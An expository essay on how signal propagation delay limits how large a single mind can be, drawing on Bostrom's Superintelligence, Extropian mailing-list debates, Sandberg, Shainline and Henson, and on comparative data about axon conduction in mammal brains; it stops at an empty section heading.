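# How Signal Delay and the Speed of Light Limit the Size of a Single Mind

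## The argument and the quantities it rests on

A signal needs time to cross any system that processes information. In a human brain the crossing takes from a few milliseconds to about a tenth of a second, depending on the nerve fibers. In a computer the size of a building it takes less than a microsecond. In a computer the size of Jupiter it would take about half a second, even at the speed of light. Several writers have concluded that a mind cannot grow without limit, because past some width signals between its parts would arrive too late for them to think together. This question comes up in neuroscience, computer engineering and speculation about far-future machines. It also bears on present AI, since companies train and run single models on thousands of chips, sometimes in more than one data center. "Mind" here means anything that takes in information, reasons and decides as one system,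 whether or not it has experiences.

### From a speed limit to a size limit

The argument has four steps.

1. Signals have a top speed. Nothing carries information faster than light in a vacuum, and most carriers are slower.
2. Parts of a system think jointly only if they exchange results, and only if those results arrive in time to affect what the other parts do next.
3. An exchange takes at least as long as the distance divided by the signal speed, so a wider system needs more time for it.
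4. A system that grows wider must therefore wait longer for each joint step, exchange results less often, or split into parts that do most of their thinking separately.

Nobody in the dispute contests the speed limit, and no arrangement of parts avoids it. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a 1999 message about the design of giant computers, Robert Bradbury recalled a result by the computer scientist Paul Vitányi that even wiring through extra dimensions of space would not remove the delay if signals in the wires went no faster than light.

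The main disagreement is over how much information the parts of a mind must exchange in order to think, and how soon. A thousand computers that each search one part of a list for a name exchange almost nothing until one of them finds it, so they could be on different planets. A thousand computers that simulate the weather, each for its own patch of sky, need their neighbors' results at every step. The speed of light doesn't determine whether a large mind would be more like the search or the weather simulation.

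People who accept the argument also draw different conclusions from it. Some say a very large mind would be slower. Showing this requires finding out how many steps in a piece of thinking must wait for a distant result, and how much useful work the parts can do in the meantime. Others say it would be more modular, with dense traffic inside compact regions and sparse traffic between them. The evidence for this is in the wiring of brains and computers of different sizes. A modular system need not be slow, since one region may handle most questions alone. The boldest conclusion is that a very large mind would be less unified, with its parts holding different beliefs or pursuing different aims at the same moment, until it was no longer clear that there was only one mind. Establishing this requires an account of what makes something a single mind, as well as evidence about timing and wiring.

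Signal delay tends to make a mind either slower or less unified, rather than both. A mind can stay unified by waiting for all its parts to catch up, which slows it down, or keep its speed by not waiting and lose some of its unity. Keith Henson, an engineer and longtime writer on space settlement, links the two effects in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He wrote that delays would reduce thinking speed, since a mind cannot "be of one mind" while much of it is unaware of the current situation.

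### Delay, capacity and the integration window

Latency is the time a message takes to get from sender to receiver, however small the message. Bandwidth is a separate quantity, the amount of data a link carries per second. A truck full of hard disks has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours. Laying a second cable beside the first doubles the bandwidth without changing the latency.

Propagation delay is the part of latency that comes from distance alone. The rest comes from switches, queues and the equipment at each end, or, in a brain, from the synapses where one nerve cell passes a signal to the next. Better engineering can shrink these other delays, but it cannot bring the propagation delay below the distance divided by the speed of light. When one part needs an answer from another, the relevant time is the round trip.

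The argument also needs an integration window, which is the time within which parts must influence one another to count as taking part in the same step of thought. No instrument measures this window directly, so anyone who gives a maximum size for a mind has assumed a value for it, whether or not they say so, and has to defend that value.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written on planet-sized computers since the 1990s, argues in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* that the importance of a signal delay usually depends on how long it is compared with a step of local processing. For the human brain, he gives delays of a few milliseconds up to 100 milliseconds, and neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second, or once every 10 milliseconds. The slowest messages in a brain therefore arrive ten cycles late. People are still single minds by any ordinary standard, so a delay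 of several cycles cannot be enough to break up a mind. Sandberg also notes that the average distance between two random points in a sphere is only about half its diameter, so the delay between a typical pair of parts is about half the maximum.

In present AI the parts are chips. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its own parameters, and passes the result to the next, so the layers must run in order. This arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the purpose, such as GPUs and TPUs. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers spread the layers over many, and those chips must exchange intermediate results. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a pass through the whole stack and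 depends on the tokens before it, so any delay between chips recurs with every token. In a training step, the model processes a batch of examples and its parameters are updated. When many accelerators share a batch, they normally combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step begins. Broadly, running a model involves small, frequent messages, for which latency matters most, while training involves large ones, for which bandwidth often matters more.

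### How fast signals travel

The table gives round figures. The last column shows how wide a system can be if a signal has to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds.

| Carrier | Speed | Time to cover 15 cm, roughly the length of a human brain | Greatest width for a 10 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical axons | about 2 m/s | 75 ms | 1 cm |
| Fastest axons | about 120 m/s | 1.3 ms | 0.6 m |
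| Light in optical fiber | about 200,000 km/s | 0.75 billionths of a second | 1,000 km |
| Light in vacuum | about 300,000 km/s | 0.5 billionths of a second | 1,500 km |

Glass slows light to about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and signals in electrical cables travel at a similar speed. These values are well established, but the value for cortical axons, the fibers that carry impulses between nerve cells in the brain's outer layer, is much less certain. An axon conducts faster if it is thick or coated in myelin, a fatty insulation, and cortical axons vary widely in both respects.

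Measurements differ accordingly. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study in mice, gives an estimate of about 0.2 m/s for thin axons without myelin. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* reports about 13 m/s in people, from electrical stimulation of the exposed brain during surgery, but distance explained less than 5 percent of the variation in arrival times. *Synchronization of Isolated Downstates (K-Complexes) May Be Caused by Cortically-Induced Disruption* cites earlier scalp recordings of slow waves, which averaged 2.5 m/s and took about 120 milliseconds to travel from the front of the head to the back. A wave passes through many cells, so its speed is not that of a single axon. Two meters per second is a middling value among these estimates, which span a roughly 65-fold range.

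### Bostrom's comparison

The best-known use of such figures is in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that greatly outperform people. Bostrom asked how large a system could be if a signal had to make a round trip between any two of its elements in under 10 milliseconds. At 120 m/s, a signal covers 0.6 meters in the 5 milliseconds available each way. A sphere 0.6 meters across has a volume of 0.11 cubic meters, which is Bostrom's limit for a biological brain. For an electronic system, Bostrom assumed signals at 70 percent of the speed of light. The sphere could then be about 1,050 kilometers across, with a volume of 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic meters, about the size of a dwarf planet.

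The gap is so large because volume grows with the cube of width. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, puts the advantage in communication speed at about two million. Cubing an advantage of that order gives a difference of eighteen orders of magnitude in volume. Bostrom concluded that slow nerve signals limit how big a brain can be and still work as a single unit, and that machines are free of this limit.

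The arithmetic is right, but the result for brains depends heavily on the choice of axon. The fastest axons would allow a brain about eighty times the volume of a human one. Typical cortical axons would allow a width of only one centimeter, which every human brain far exceeds. Since human brains do work as single units, either the signals that matter travel along the fast axons or 10 milliseconds is too strict a window for a brain.

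The machine's size limit assumes that both systems get the same 10-millisecond window. A machine with faster parts does far more work in that time than a brain does, so its parts would be correspondingly more out of date with one another when a message arrived. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, estimates that hardware from 2025 could carry out human-style thinking 10,000 times faster than people do, even if each nerve impulse took a thousand transistor operations in a row. Shrinking the window by the same factor reduces the permitted width in fiber from 1,000 kilometers to 100 meters. Bostrom was aware of this effect, and writes in the same chapter that very fast minds that need to interact often might move into computers in one building to avoid the delays. The dwarf planet is therefore the limit for a machine that needs to coordinate its parts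 about as often as a brain does, and a machine that made full use of its speed would have to be much smaller.

### The dispute among the Extropians

Doubts about very large minds are older than Bostrom's book. In the 1990s they came up repeatedly on the Extropians' mailing list. *A double feature on the extropians* describes the Extropians as an online group of techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to go beyond human limits. Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson were among its prominent members. A favorite subject was the Jupiter brain, a hypothetical planet-sized computer that would host one mind or many.

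In September 1997 a member named Forrest Bishop questioned whether such a thing could keep a single identity. His message survives in a reply by Paul Hughes (1997), *Re: goo prophylaxis: consensus*. If the mind has two centers far apart, both keep changing while a message travels between them. If the delay is long enough, the distant center may have developed "a will and outlook too different" to count as the same being. Bishop thought a single identity would be very complicated across a planet, very unlikely across a solar system and impossible between stars.

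This is the simplest form of the argument for "less unified", but it omits how fast the centers drift apart. The harm from delay is proportional to that rate, and Bishop didn't give one. Centers that deal with different surroundings will drift, though perhaps only in small matters, and there is no drift at all if both run the same program on the same inputs.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a later essay, uses human history as a guide to the drift. When messages took months to cross a continent, a delay more than a billion times longer than the basic step of thought, groups came up with new ideas faster than the ideas could spread, and dialects grew into separate languages. The parallel makes drift plausible, but these people were separate minds from the start, with no design to hold them together.

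Hal Finney, another member, expected that a super-mind might find it convenient to give its parts some autonomy, much as Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had pictured the human mind as a society of simpler subsystems. Finney did not think this modularity would make the mind lose its identity, because people also have trouble choosing between conflicting options. Hughes sided with Bishop, but for an economic reason unrelated to signal speed. Hughes thought a decentralized network of many identities would be more inventive than one central mind, as markets had outdone Soviet planning.

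The sharpest reply came the next morning, when Dan Clemmensen (1997) suggested that a nerve pulse takes about as long to cross a human brain as light takes to cross a star. If so, Bishop's reasoning would imply that people are not single minds either. Light needs more than four seconds to cross the Sun, so a planet would have been a better example. Light would cross the Earth in about 43 milliseconds, well within the range of delays inside a human head. An Earth-sized mind whose parts worked at the pace of neurons would therefore face only delays that human brains already cope with.

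The subject returned in October 1998, when a member signing as den Otter claimed that bigger is better and that microbe-sized minds would stand no chance against a Jupiter brain. Hanson (1998) objected that the fair comparison was with a group of small minds of equal total cost, which for a planet of 10<sup>30</sup> grams might mean 10<sup>30</sup> minds of one gram each. Mark Grant asked how fast anyone could think when light took nearly a second to cross their brain, and expected Jupiter brains to be useful mainly for running trillions of uploads (software copies of people) in one shared world. Den Otter (1998) replied that a small part of the mass would run the "essential self", while the rest would hold backups or work on low-priority problems at a slower rate. This design meets Grant's objection by making the part that thinks as a single mind much smaller than Jupiter, which gives up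 the original claim.

John Clark tried to estimate how large a brain could be and still count as one mind. Taking nerve signals at 100 m/s and light as three million times faster, Clark calculated that light would cross a brain 600 miles wide in the time nerve signals take to cross a human one. That is close to the width Bostrom's assumptions gave sixteen years later. Clark thought people would probably regard anything much larger as a colony of similar, closely cooperating individuals, though this was "a matter of taste". Clark also held that the 600-mile brain would think at least three million times faster than a person, which does not follow. If a signal takes as long to cross it as to cross a human brain, any thought that involves the whole brain proceeds at roughly human speed, and only thoughts confined to a small region can go faster. Another member had already raised this problem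 with Clark, asking what use a huge brain at human speed would be against tiny minds that could think much faster.

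## How signal speed and thinking speed together set a maximum size

Bostrom's dwarf planet and Clark's 600-mile brain come from the same short formula. Suppose that signals in a system travel at speed *v*, and that its parts must influence one another within an integration window of length *T*. A signal that leaves one edge as the window opens has covered a distance *vT* by the time it closes. To reach the far edge in time, the signal needs a system whose width *d* satisfies

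*d* ≤ *vT*

If the far edge must also reply within the window, signals cross the system twice and the limit falls to *vT*/2. The coherent diameter is the greatest width that meets the condition.

With a window of 100 milliseconds and signals at the speed of light, the coherent diameter is 30,000 kilometers, or 15,000 if a reply must also arrive within that time. The Earth, about 12,700 kilometers across, fits within both limits. With nerve signals at 2 m/s, the same window gives a diameter of 20 centimeters, or 10 with a reply. A human brain is about 15 centimeters long, so it fits only if one-way messages are enough.

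Signal speed can be measured, but writers who use the rule have to assume the time window, and they have chosen it in different ways.

### Delay in processing steps

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg compares signal delay with local processing using the ratio *L*/*t*, where *L* is the transmission time and *t* is the length of one processing step. For the human brain, the ratio is about 0.1 to 10. In a microprocessor, a step takes about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) and a signal moving at a tenth of the speed of light crosses the chip in about 0.3 nanoseconds, so the ratio is about 0.3. Both ratios are within about a factor of ten of one, although the chip's steps are ten million times shorter than the brain's.

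Sandberg then works out how large a system can be if the ratio has to stay close to one, so that a signal can cross the system in about one processing cycle. With nanosecond cycles and signals at light speed, the system can be up to 30 centimeters wide. With cycles a million times shorter, the limit is less than a thousandth of a millimeter. A planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometers needs a cycle of 0.04 seconds, so its parts can take 25 steps a second, or half as many if each step has to wait for a reply.

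Two examples are weak evidence that a ratio of one is required. Chip designers keep the ratio low because parts that share a clock need their inputs before the next tick. The brain has no such clock, and its ratio varies a hundredfold. If a ratio of ten is tolerable, as it seems to be for the slowest connections in a brain, the same planet could run at 250 steps a second.

Because the ratio is a pure number, it does not change when a system grows and slows by the same factor. If a machine becomes a thousand times wider and each part becomes a thousand times slower, every signal still arrives at the same step as before, so the machine goes through exactly the same computation, a thousand times more slowly. The rule therefore sets no absolute maximum size for a mind, because the maximum grows in proportion as the mind's parts slow down.

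The parts also take up room. Sandberg points out that an element such as a transistor cannot finish a cycle faster than light crosses it, or it would not work as one element. If elements run at that limit, a signal crosses one of them per cycle, so a system with a ratio of one has room for only one element. A large synchronized system needs elements that are slow for their size, or its ratio will be well above one.

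Sandberg proposes getting past the limit with a hierarchy, in which small subsystems stay synchronized internally and exchange messages with one another on a slower timescale, roughly as computers on the Web do. The outside universe might seem to move at a convenient pace for a whole civilization built this way, but seem frozen to its individual members, who think much faster.

### The pool of neurons that can synchronize

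In *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, Shainline (2018) uses one period of a brain rhythm as the window. Jeffrey Shainline is a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology who designs artificial neurons that compute with superconducting circuits and send their signals as light. He starts from a view common in neuroscience, that small groups of neurons combine information by briefly firing in step at high frequencies, and that larger regions do the same at lower frequencies.

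The derivation uses two neurons a distance *d* apart. The first fires, and the second fires a moment later. The first can have helped cause the second spike only if its pulse had time to cover the distance. A rhythm of frequency *f* has a period of 1/*f*, so the first neuron can bring the second into step within one period only if *d* ≤ *v*/*f*. Shainline calls all the neurons within such a reach of one another the neuronal pool. If each neuron has width *w*, then *v*/*f* divided by *w* is the number of neurons that fit across the pool, and the total is

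*N* = (*v*/*wf*)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *n* is 2 for a flat sheet and 3 for a solid block.

Shainline considers two objections to using a single period. Synchronizing might require a signal back from the second neuron, which would halve the width. Or the first neuron might send a steady train of pulses, which would eventually make the second fire at the same frequency at any distance. He replies to the second objection that a response more than one period late does little to help combine information efficiently. That is a reasonable judgment about efficiency, but it doesn't justify a sharp cutoff at exactly one period.

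Shainline tests the formula on the human cortex, which unfolds into a sheet of about 0.095 square meters with 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> neurons. Dividing the area among the neurons gives each a width of 2.4 micrometers. He uses a signal speed of 2 m/s and a frequency of 6 Hz, the middle of the theta band (4 to 8 Hz), which many neuroscientists think helps integrate information across the cortex. With *n* = 2, the formula gives 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, close to the real number.

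The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Because *w* was calculated from the cortex's area and number of neurons, it cancels out, and the test only compares (*v*/*f*)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.11 square meters, with the cortex's area of 0.095 square meters. Raising the frequency from 4 to 8 Hz, both within the theta band, cuts the predicted number of neurons fourfold, from 4.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup>. Requiring a reply would also cut the original number fourfold, leaving less than a third of the cortex in the pool. The prediction is just as sensitive to signal speed, and published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of 65, or more than 4,000 when squared. Long nerve fibers also take shortcuts beneath the folds instead of following the sheet. If 2 m/s is the right speed, the test does show that a human cortex is about as wide as a theta rhythm would allow, to within a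 factor of a few.

For machines that signal with light, Shainline calculates much larger pools. At 1 MHz, a million cycles a second, the width is 300 meters and the area about 10<sup>5</sup> square meters, the size of a large data center. At 1 kHz the rule allows a width of 300 kilometers, so an asteroid 60 kilometers across could integrate information at that frequency. In the theta band, at a few cycles per second, the pool could cover the Earth. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (Shainline, Chiles and colleagues, 2018) gives a frequency of 10 Hz for a pool the size of the Earth's surface.

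Shainline also estimates that a light-speed pool could hold about 10<sup>10</sup> times as many synapses as the brain. The artificial synapses would be nearly a thousand times wider than biological ones, but the signals would be 150 million times faster, which far outweighs the difference in size. Shainline and colleagues use the same rule but get 10<sup>12</sup> because they count neurons instead. Their artificial neurons have about 200 synapses each, compared with roughly 10,000 in the cortex, so counting neurons makes the machine's advantage look about 50 times larger. Neither estimate includes space for cooling or for fiber between distant modules. To allow for this, Shainline supposes that the true advantage might be only the square root of 10<sup>10</sup>, which would still mean 100,000 times as many synapses as the brain.

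Like Bostrom's comparison, these ratios assume that the machine and the brain run at the same pace. At 1 MHz the machine loses almost all of its size advantage. A single layer of Shainline's hardware covering a large data center would have about 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, compared with 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> in a human cortex. The machine would be a mind of roughly human size that integrates information about 170,000 times as often as a human mind does. Stacking layers would make it larger, and Shainline and colleagues put 100 trillion neurons in such a building, about 70 times what one layer could hold. With one layer or many, Shainline expects power consumption to limit networks of this size before signal speed does.

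### Trading size for speed

The table applies the rule to light-speed signals, starting with a 100-millisecond window for a mind that thinks at human pace. With optical fiber, each width would be a third smaller.

| Speed of thought, relative to a human | Window | Greatest width, one-way messages | Greatest width, with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 100 s | 30 million km | 15 million km |
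| Same | 100 ms | 30,000 km | 15,000 km |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 ms | 30 km | 15 km |
| 1 million times | 0.1 millionths of a second | 30 m | 15 m |
| 1 billion times | 0.1 billionths of a second | 3 cm | 1.5 cm |

A planet-sized mind that speeds up a thousandfold must therefore shrink to the size of a city, and another thousandfold speedup shrinks it to the size of a house. Each step cuts its volume by a factor of a billion. If its parts stay the same size, the number of parts falls by the same factor, so a faster mind must also be simpler.

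Henson reached similar distances by considering conversation. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (2012), Henson described people who had moved their minds into computers and competed to think as fast as possible. A brain works at about 200 Hz, so hardware at a modest 200 MHz would run it a million times faster. Henson allowed two subjective seconds for a remark to arrive and a reply to return, as on a satellite telephone call. At a millionfold speed-up, that keeps everyone within 300 meters of one another. Henson imagined a hollow sphere of that width, deep in the ocean for cooling, which would hold 28 million minds in a single layer, each in a 10-centimeter cube. Each further tenfold gain in speed would cut the population a hundredfold, so a community running 100 million times faster than people would have only 2,800 members.

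Beyond the sphere, signals take a very long time in subjective terms. At a millionfold speed-up, light covers only 300 meters per subjective second, about the speed of a jetliner, as Resch (2024) remarked in *Upload/Download* when discussing Henson's essay. Henson gives the wait for an answer as three days from the other side of the Earth, two months from the Moon and 2,169 years from the far side of the Earth's orbit. These figures are too high, and the correct values are about a day and a half, one month and 63 years. The last error matters because Henson calls two thousand years a long response time for a single political community, and gives up on surrounding a star with computers partly for that reason. Sixty-three years is still a long wait, but human institutions have lasted longer.

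Speeding up a mind also reduces its bandwidth in subjective time. If it runs a million times faster, a link that carries a gigabit per second delivers only a kilobit per subjective second, though adding cables can fix this. The essay that used the history of languages as a guide to drift concludes that at a billionfold speed-up, the core of a mind would have to fit in something like a desktop computer, though the mind could consult a larger store of knowledge further away with some delay.

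Robin Hanson accepted most of Henson's arithmetic but rejected its assumptions. Hanson calls such software minds ems. In *Henson On Ems*, published on Overcoming Bias, he objected that running a million times faster should cost a million times more, which few ems could afford. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected a typical speed of about a thousand times human. Ems at that speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality if they were within 15 kilometers of one another, because the signal delay would stay below their reaction time. This distance, about the size of a city, matches the table's figure for a thousandfold speed-up with a reply. On this view, cost would stop minds from speeding up long before they had to crowd into a 300-meter sphere. Hanson also notes on Overcoming Bias that the distance between two ems who want to talk sets a top speed, beyond which the delay becomes awkward.

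Hanson also objects to Henson's assumption that a community's natural size is the distance over which people can chat without delay. History offers little support for it. People kept up shared cultures when messages took weeks, and they still have many separate cultures now that anyone can telephone anyone. City sizes have depended more on how far people can travel in an hour. Many community activities need no quick reply, and these hold communities together over much longer distances than conversation could.

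### How often distant parts need an answer

The same gap runs through the rule for single minds. Nothing in *d* ≤ *vT* determines how often distant parts have to exchange signals. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a thought takes *S* steps in a row, each lasting a time *t*, and *k* of those steps must wait for an answer from the far side of the system. The whole thought takes

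*St* + 2*kd*/*v*

The first term is processing and the second is waiting. The two are equal, and the thought takes twice as long as it would with no delay, when

*d* = (*S*/*k*) × *vt*/2

If every step has to wait, *S*/*k* is one, and the result is the original rule with a reply included. If only one step in a hundred has to wait, the system can be a hundred times wider for the same loss of speed.

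AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints an estimate by Bostrom with realistic numbers. Anything a brain does in under a second can use at most about a hundred operations in sequence, so each takes about 10 milliseconds. With light-speed signals, a mind that waited for a reply from its far side at every step could be 1,500 kilometers wide before its thoughts took twice as long. A mind that did so once per thought could be 150,000 kilometers wide, slightly wider than Jupiter. The two minds have the same parts, signal speed and thinking speed, and differ only in how they divide the work among the parts. Even the larger figure is pessimistic, since it assumes that the parts do nothing useful while they wait.

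Brain rhythms don't determine a single time window either, since Shainline and colleagues cite oscillations in the human brain from 0.05 to 600 Hz. At a signal speed of 2 m/s, the rule gives coherent diameters from 3 millimeters to 40 meters across that range. Shainline's cortex check works because theta oscillations lie in a suitable part of the range, and the choice of theta rests on a hypothesis about its role in thinking.

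Shainline's treatment of very large systems shows how much the choice can affect the conclusion. He describes an Earth-sized network whose data-center-sized regions integrate information every microsecond, while the whole network does so several times a second. Each region goes through a hundred thousand cycles or more for each cycle of the whole, yet Shainline still counts the network as integrated. He then considers a belt of asteroids that exchange signals by light, with delays of several seconds or longer, and concludes that each asteroid would be a separate cognitive unit and the belt a community. But an asteroid running at 1 kHz, the low end of his range, would go through only a few thousand cycles while a message traveled to a neighbor three light-seconds away. By that measure, two such asteroids are more closely connected than the regions of his Earth-sized network. The belt might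 still be a community and the network a single mind, but the difference would have to depend on how the parts used one another's messages.

The philosopher Peter Suber examined the assumption of a fixed window much earlier, in *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989). He reasoned that if a mind's parts must exchange information above some minimum rate, its physical size must be limited, because beyond some point size slows the exchange. Chip designers were already shortening the half-inch paths of the previous generation for this reason. Suber's "baud rate" conflates latency with bandwidth, and the size limit follows only for latency. But Suber also doubted that any minimum rate existed. If someone could turn a knob to slow every process in a brain, its mind might fade out, or it might stay just as sharp and only think more slowly. In the second case, even people carrying pennies between pails light-years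 apart could in principle make up a mind.

Suber sets this against the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that speed matters to intelligence only relative to the surroundings. A mind slowed a hundredfold would be helpless in our world, but it would lose nothing in a world where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly. Dennett's argument does yield a window, but the window depends on the task. A signal would take about a second to cross a mind the size of Jupiter and return, so the mind could not use its far side to help catch a ball. If it had a year to plan something, it could complete more than thirty million of these round trips.

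## What conduction delay does to large animal brains

Brains are the only known minds that come in very different sizes, so we can use them to test the argument without guessing about future machines. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013) point out in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* that brain volume varies 17,000-fold among mammals alone. All these brains send signals along the same kinds of axon. If delay limits the size of a mind, the largest brains should think more slowly, divide into more separate modules, or devote much of their resources to wiring that keeps the delay down.

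### The price of a faster axon

A brain twice as wide can keep its delays the same if its axons are about twice as thick, because speed in a myelinated axon rises roughly in proportion to diameter. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014) gives a speed of about 50 m/s for an axon 10 micrometers (a hundredth of a millimeter) across. At that ratio, an axon one micrometer across would conduct at about 5 m/s, and most axons in the human brain's long-distance pathways are even thinner.

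Thicker axons take up more space. Doubling both the length and the diameter of an axon multiplies its volume by eight. Doubling the width of a brain also multiplies its volume by eight, so the wiring would still fit if the number of axons stayed the same. But larger brains usually have more neurons, and so more long axons. If all of these thickened enough to cancel the extra distance, wiring's share of the brain would rise in proportion to the number of axons. Enlarging the brain further to make room would not help, because the axons would have to lengthen and thicken again.

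According to Buzsáki and colleagues, white matter, the tissue that holds the long axons, fills about 6 percent of a hedgehog's neocortex and more than 40 percent of a human's. With full compensation, a hedgehog's white matter would fill the entire volume once its long axons had multiplied about 17-fold. Liewald and colleagues credit *Time is of the essence* (Ringo and colleagues, 1994) with a similar conclusion, that a human brain with the conduction times of a small brain would be impossibly large. Thick, heavily myelinated axons also use much more energy, even when they carry no signals, according to the 2025 study *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*. Optical fiber doesn't have this trade-off, because light doesn't travel faster in a thicker strand.

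Large brains have a few very thick axons among many thin ones. Liewald and colleagues examined white matter from three human donors and a macaque under an electron microscope. Average axon diameters were mostly below one micrometer in both species. The largest axon they could find measured 9 micrometers in the human tissue and 6.5 in the macaque's. The human tissue was too decayed to show unmyelinated axons, so these figures leave out the slowest connections.

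*Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (Wang and colleagues, 2008) compared species over a much wider range, down to shrews. Wang and colleagues estimated how long a signal would take to cross the brain along the ten widest axons in each 10,000 square micrometers of tissue, or along the single widest in the smallest animals. These fastest crossings took 1 to 5 milliseconds whatever the size of the brain, while the average for all myelinated axons rose steeply as brains got larger. Wang and colleagues interpret this mixture of fast and slow axons as a compromise between volume and conduction time, within the limits of the energy supply.

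The thickness of most axons may not be quite so constant. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, a 2013 study, estimated from white matter volume and cell counts that average axon thickness in rodent white matter doubles with a tenfold increase in cortical neurons. The same calculation using white matter mass instead of volume gave almost no increase, so the method is sensitive to which measurement is used.

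### How much longer signals take

The corpus callosum, the main bundle of axons between the two hemispheres, is a convenient place to measure delay because its length grows with the brain. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (Caminiti et al., 2009) compared callosal axons in macaques, chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees had slightly thicker axons than macaques, because they had more large ones, but human axons were no thicker than those of chimpanzees. Because signals travel farther in larger brains, the expected delay between hemispheres doubled from macaque to human, and the spread between fast and slow connections grew about threefold.

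Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015) covered more species, and corrected their results in *Correction to ‘The corpus callosum in primates’*. The corrected table gives one-way crossing times for 15 animals of 14 primate species, as implied by each animal's median axon and by its 95th-percentile axon, which is thicker, and therefore faster, than 95 percent of the others. Bennett (2026) reanalyzed these times in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* as a lower limit on the integration window of any process that needs both hemispheres. Over a 148-fold range of brain mass, the delay rose 3.36-fold for median axons and 3.12-fold for fast axons. Four of the 15 animals had median delays above 25 milliseconds, and ten had fast-axon delays above 5 milliseconds.

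Bennett fitted a power law in which delay is proportional to brain mass raised to some exponent. The exponent was 0.224 for median axons (uncertainty interval 0.168 to 0.283) and 0.197 for fast axons (0.116 to 0.289). If axons were no faster in bigger brains, delay would grow with the width of the brain, which is proportional to the cube root of its mass. The exponent would then be 0.333, and delay would rise 5.3-fold over the 148-fold range of brain mass. If faster axons made up for all the extra distance, the exponent would be zero. Both intervals exclude both values, so faster axons in bigger primate brains make up for only part of the extra distance. Axon speed rose by a factor of two at most over the same range.

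The data set is small, with about one animal per species. The crossing times are calculated from axon diameter and path length, and Bennett did not correct for shared ancestry, although related species are not fully independent evidence. The fit still agrees with the earlier comparison of macaques and humans. A human brain has about 14 times the mass of a macaque's, so an exponent of 0.224 predicts a delay 1.8 times as long, close to the doubling that Caminiti and colleagues expected.

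Direct recordings suggest more compensation. A December 2025 rat study, *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities*, timed the first response in one hemisphere to stimulation of the other. The crossing times were comparable to those that other researchers had measured in people and measured or predicted in monkeys, although the human path is much longer. But the fastest axons produce the first response, and Liewald and colleagues warn that electrical recordings generally tend to overrepresent these axons. The rat result and the primate one are compatible if, in larger brains, conduction speeds up enough to offset the longer distance in the fastest few axons but not in the rest.

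### Rhythms that keep their pace

Buzsáki and colleagues address whether the fastest few are enough. Brain rhythms give neurons recurring windows in which to combine incoming signals. If the windows stay the same length as a brain grows, something has to make up for the longer distances. Buzsáki and colleagues find that most rhythms hardly change. Every known type in the human brain also occurs in other mammals, at much the same frequency and in the same kinds of behavior.

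Their explanation is the small population of thick axons. In the human corpus callosum, most axons are less than 0.8 micrometers across, but the thickest 0.1 percent can exceed 10. Buzsáki and colleagues calculate that a conduction speed of 5 m/s is enough to keep gamma rhythms, at 30 to 80 cycles a second, in step between a mouse's hemispheres. At that speed, a signal crosses the 5 to 10 millimeters between them (the paper prints micrometers, evidently by mistake) in 1 to 2 milliseconds. The human distance is 14 times as long, but an axon that conducts at 50 m/s would cover it in 1.4 to 2.8 milliseconds, a small part of a gamma cycle, which lasts 12 to 33 milliseconds. Bennett's fast axons are at the 95th percentile, well below the thickest 0.1 percent, so a rising delay among them doesn't refute this explanation.

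The slow waves of sleep travel at 1.2 to 7 m/s in people but only 0.02 to 0.1 m/s in rats. Buzsáki and colleagues think the higher speed in people keeps the timing of corresponding brain regions similar in the two species. But a rat's brain is only about 2 centimeters long, so at these speeds a wave would cross a human brain sooner than a rat's. The two sets of recordings probably don't measure quite the same thing.

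A preserved rhythm is also weaker evidence than it seems for preserved communication, because two regions can oscillate in sync while each works with old results from the other. Local circuits and the chemistry of cells set many of the frequencies, and muscles that contract at similar speeds in all mammals may help to set them too. Simulations that Buzsáki and colleagues cite show that three or more groups of neurons, connected in both directions and with similar natural frequencies, can synchronize despite long delays between them. Synchrony does depend on the connections, since slow waves in the two hemispheres of a cat's brain become largely independent after surgeons cut the corpus callosum.

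One major rhythm, theta, does slow down in larger brains. In the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, it runs at 6 to 10 cycles a second in rodents, 4 to 6 in carnivores and 1 to 4 in people. The hippocampus is a single module with long connections throughout, whereas the rest of the cortex grows mainly by adding modules. Buzsáki and colleagues speculate that conduction delay therefore limits the growth of the hippocampus and slows its rhythm. If they are right, theta is the closest thing in biology to the size rule's trade of speed for size.

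*A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation*, a more recent paper on human memory, fits the same trend and reports a coordinating rhythm of about 2 cycles a second. It also gives the theta range as 5 to 12 cycles a second in mice and rats, and 3 to 7 in a group that includes rabbits, cats, primates and bats. Bats have small brains, so size cannot be the only influence.

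### Whether larger brains answer more slowly

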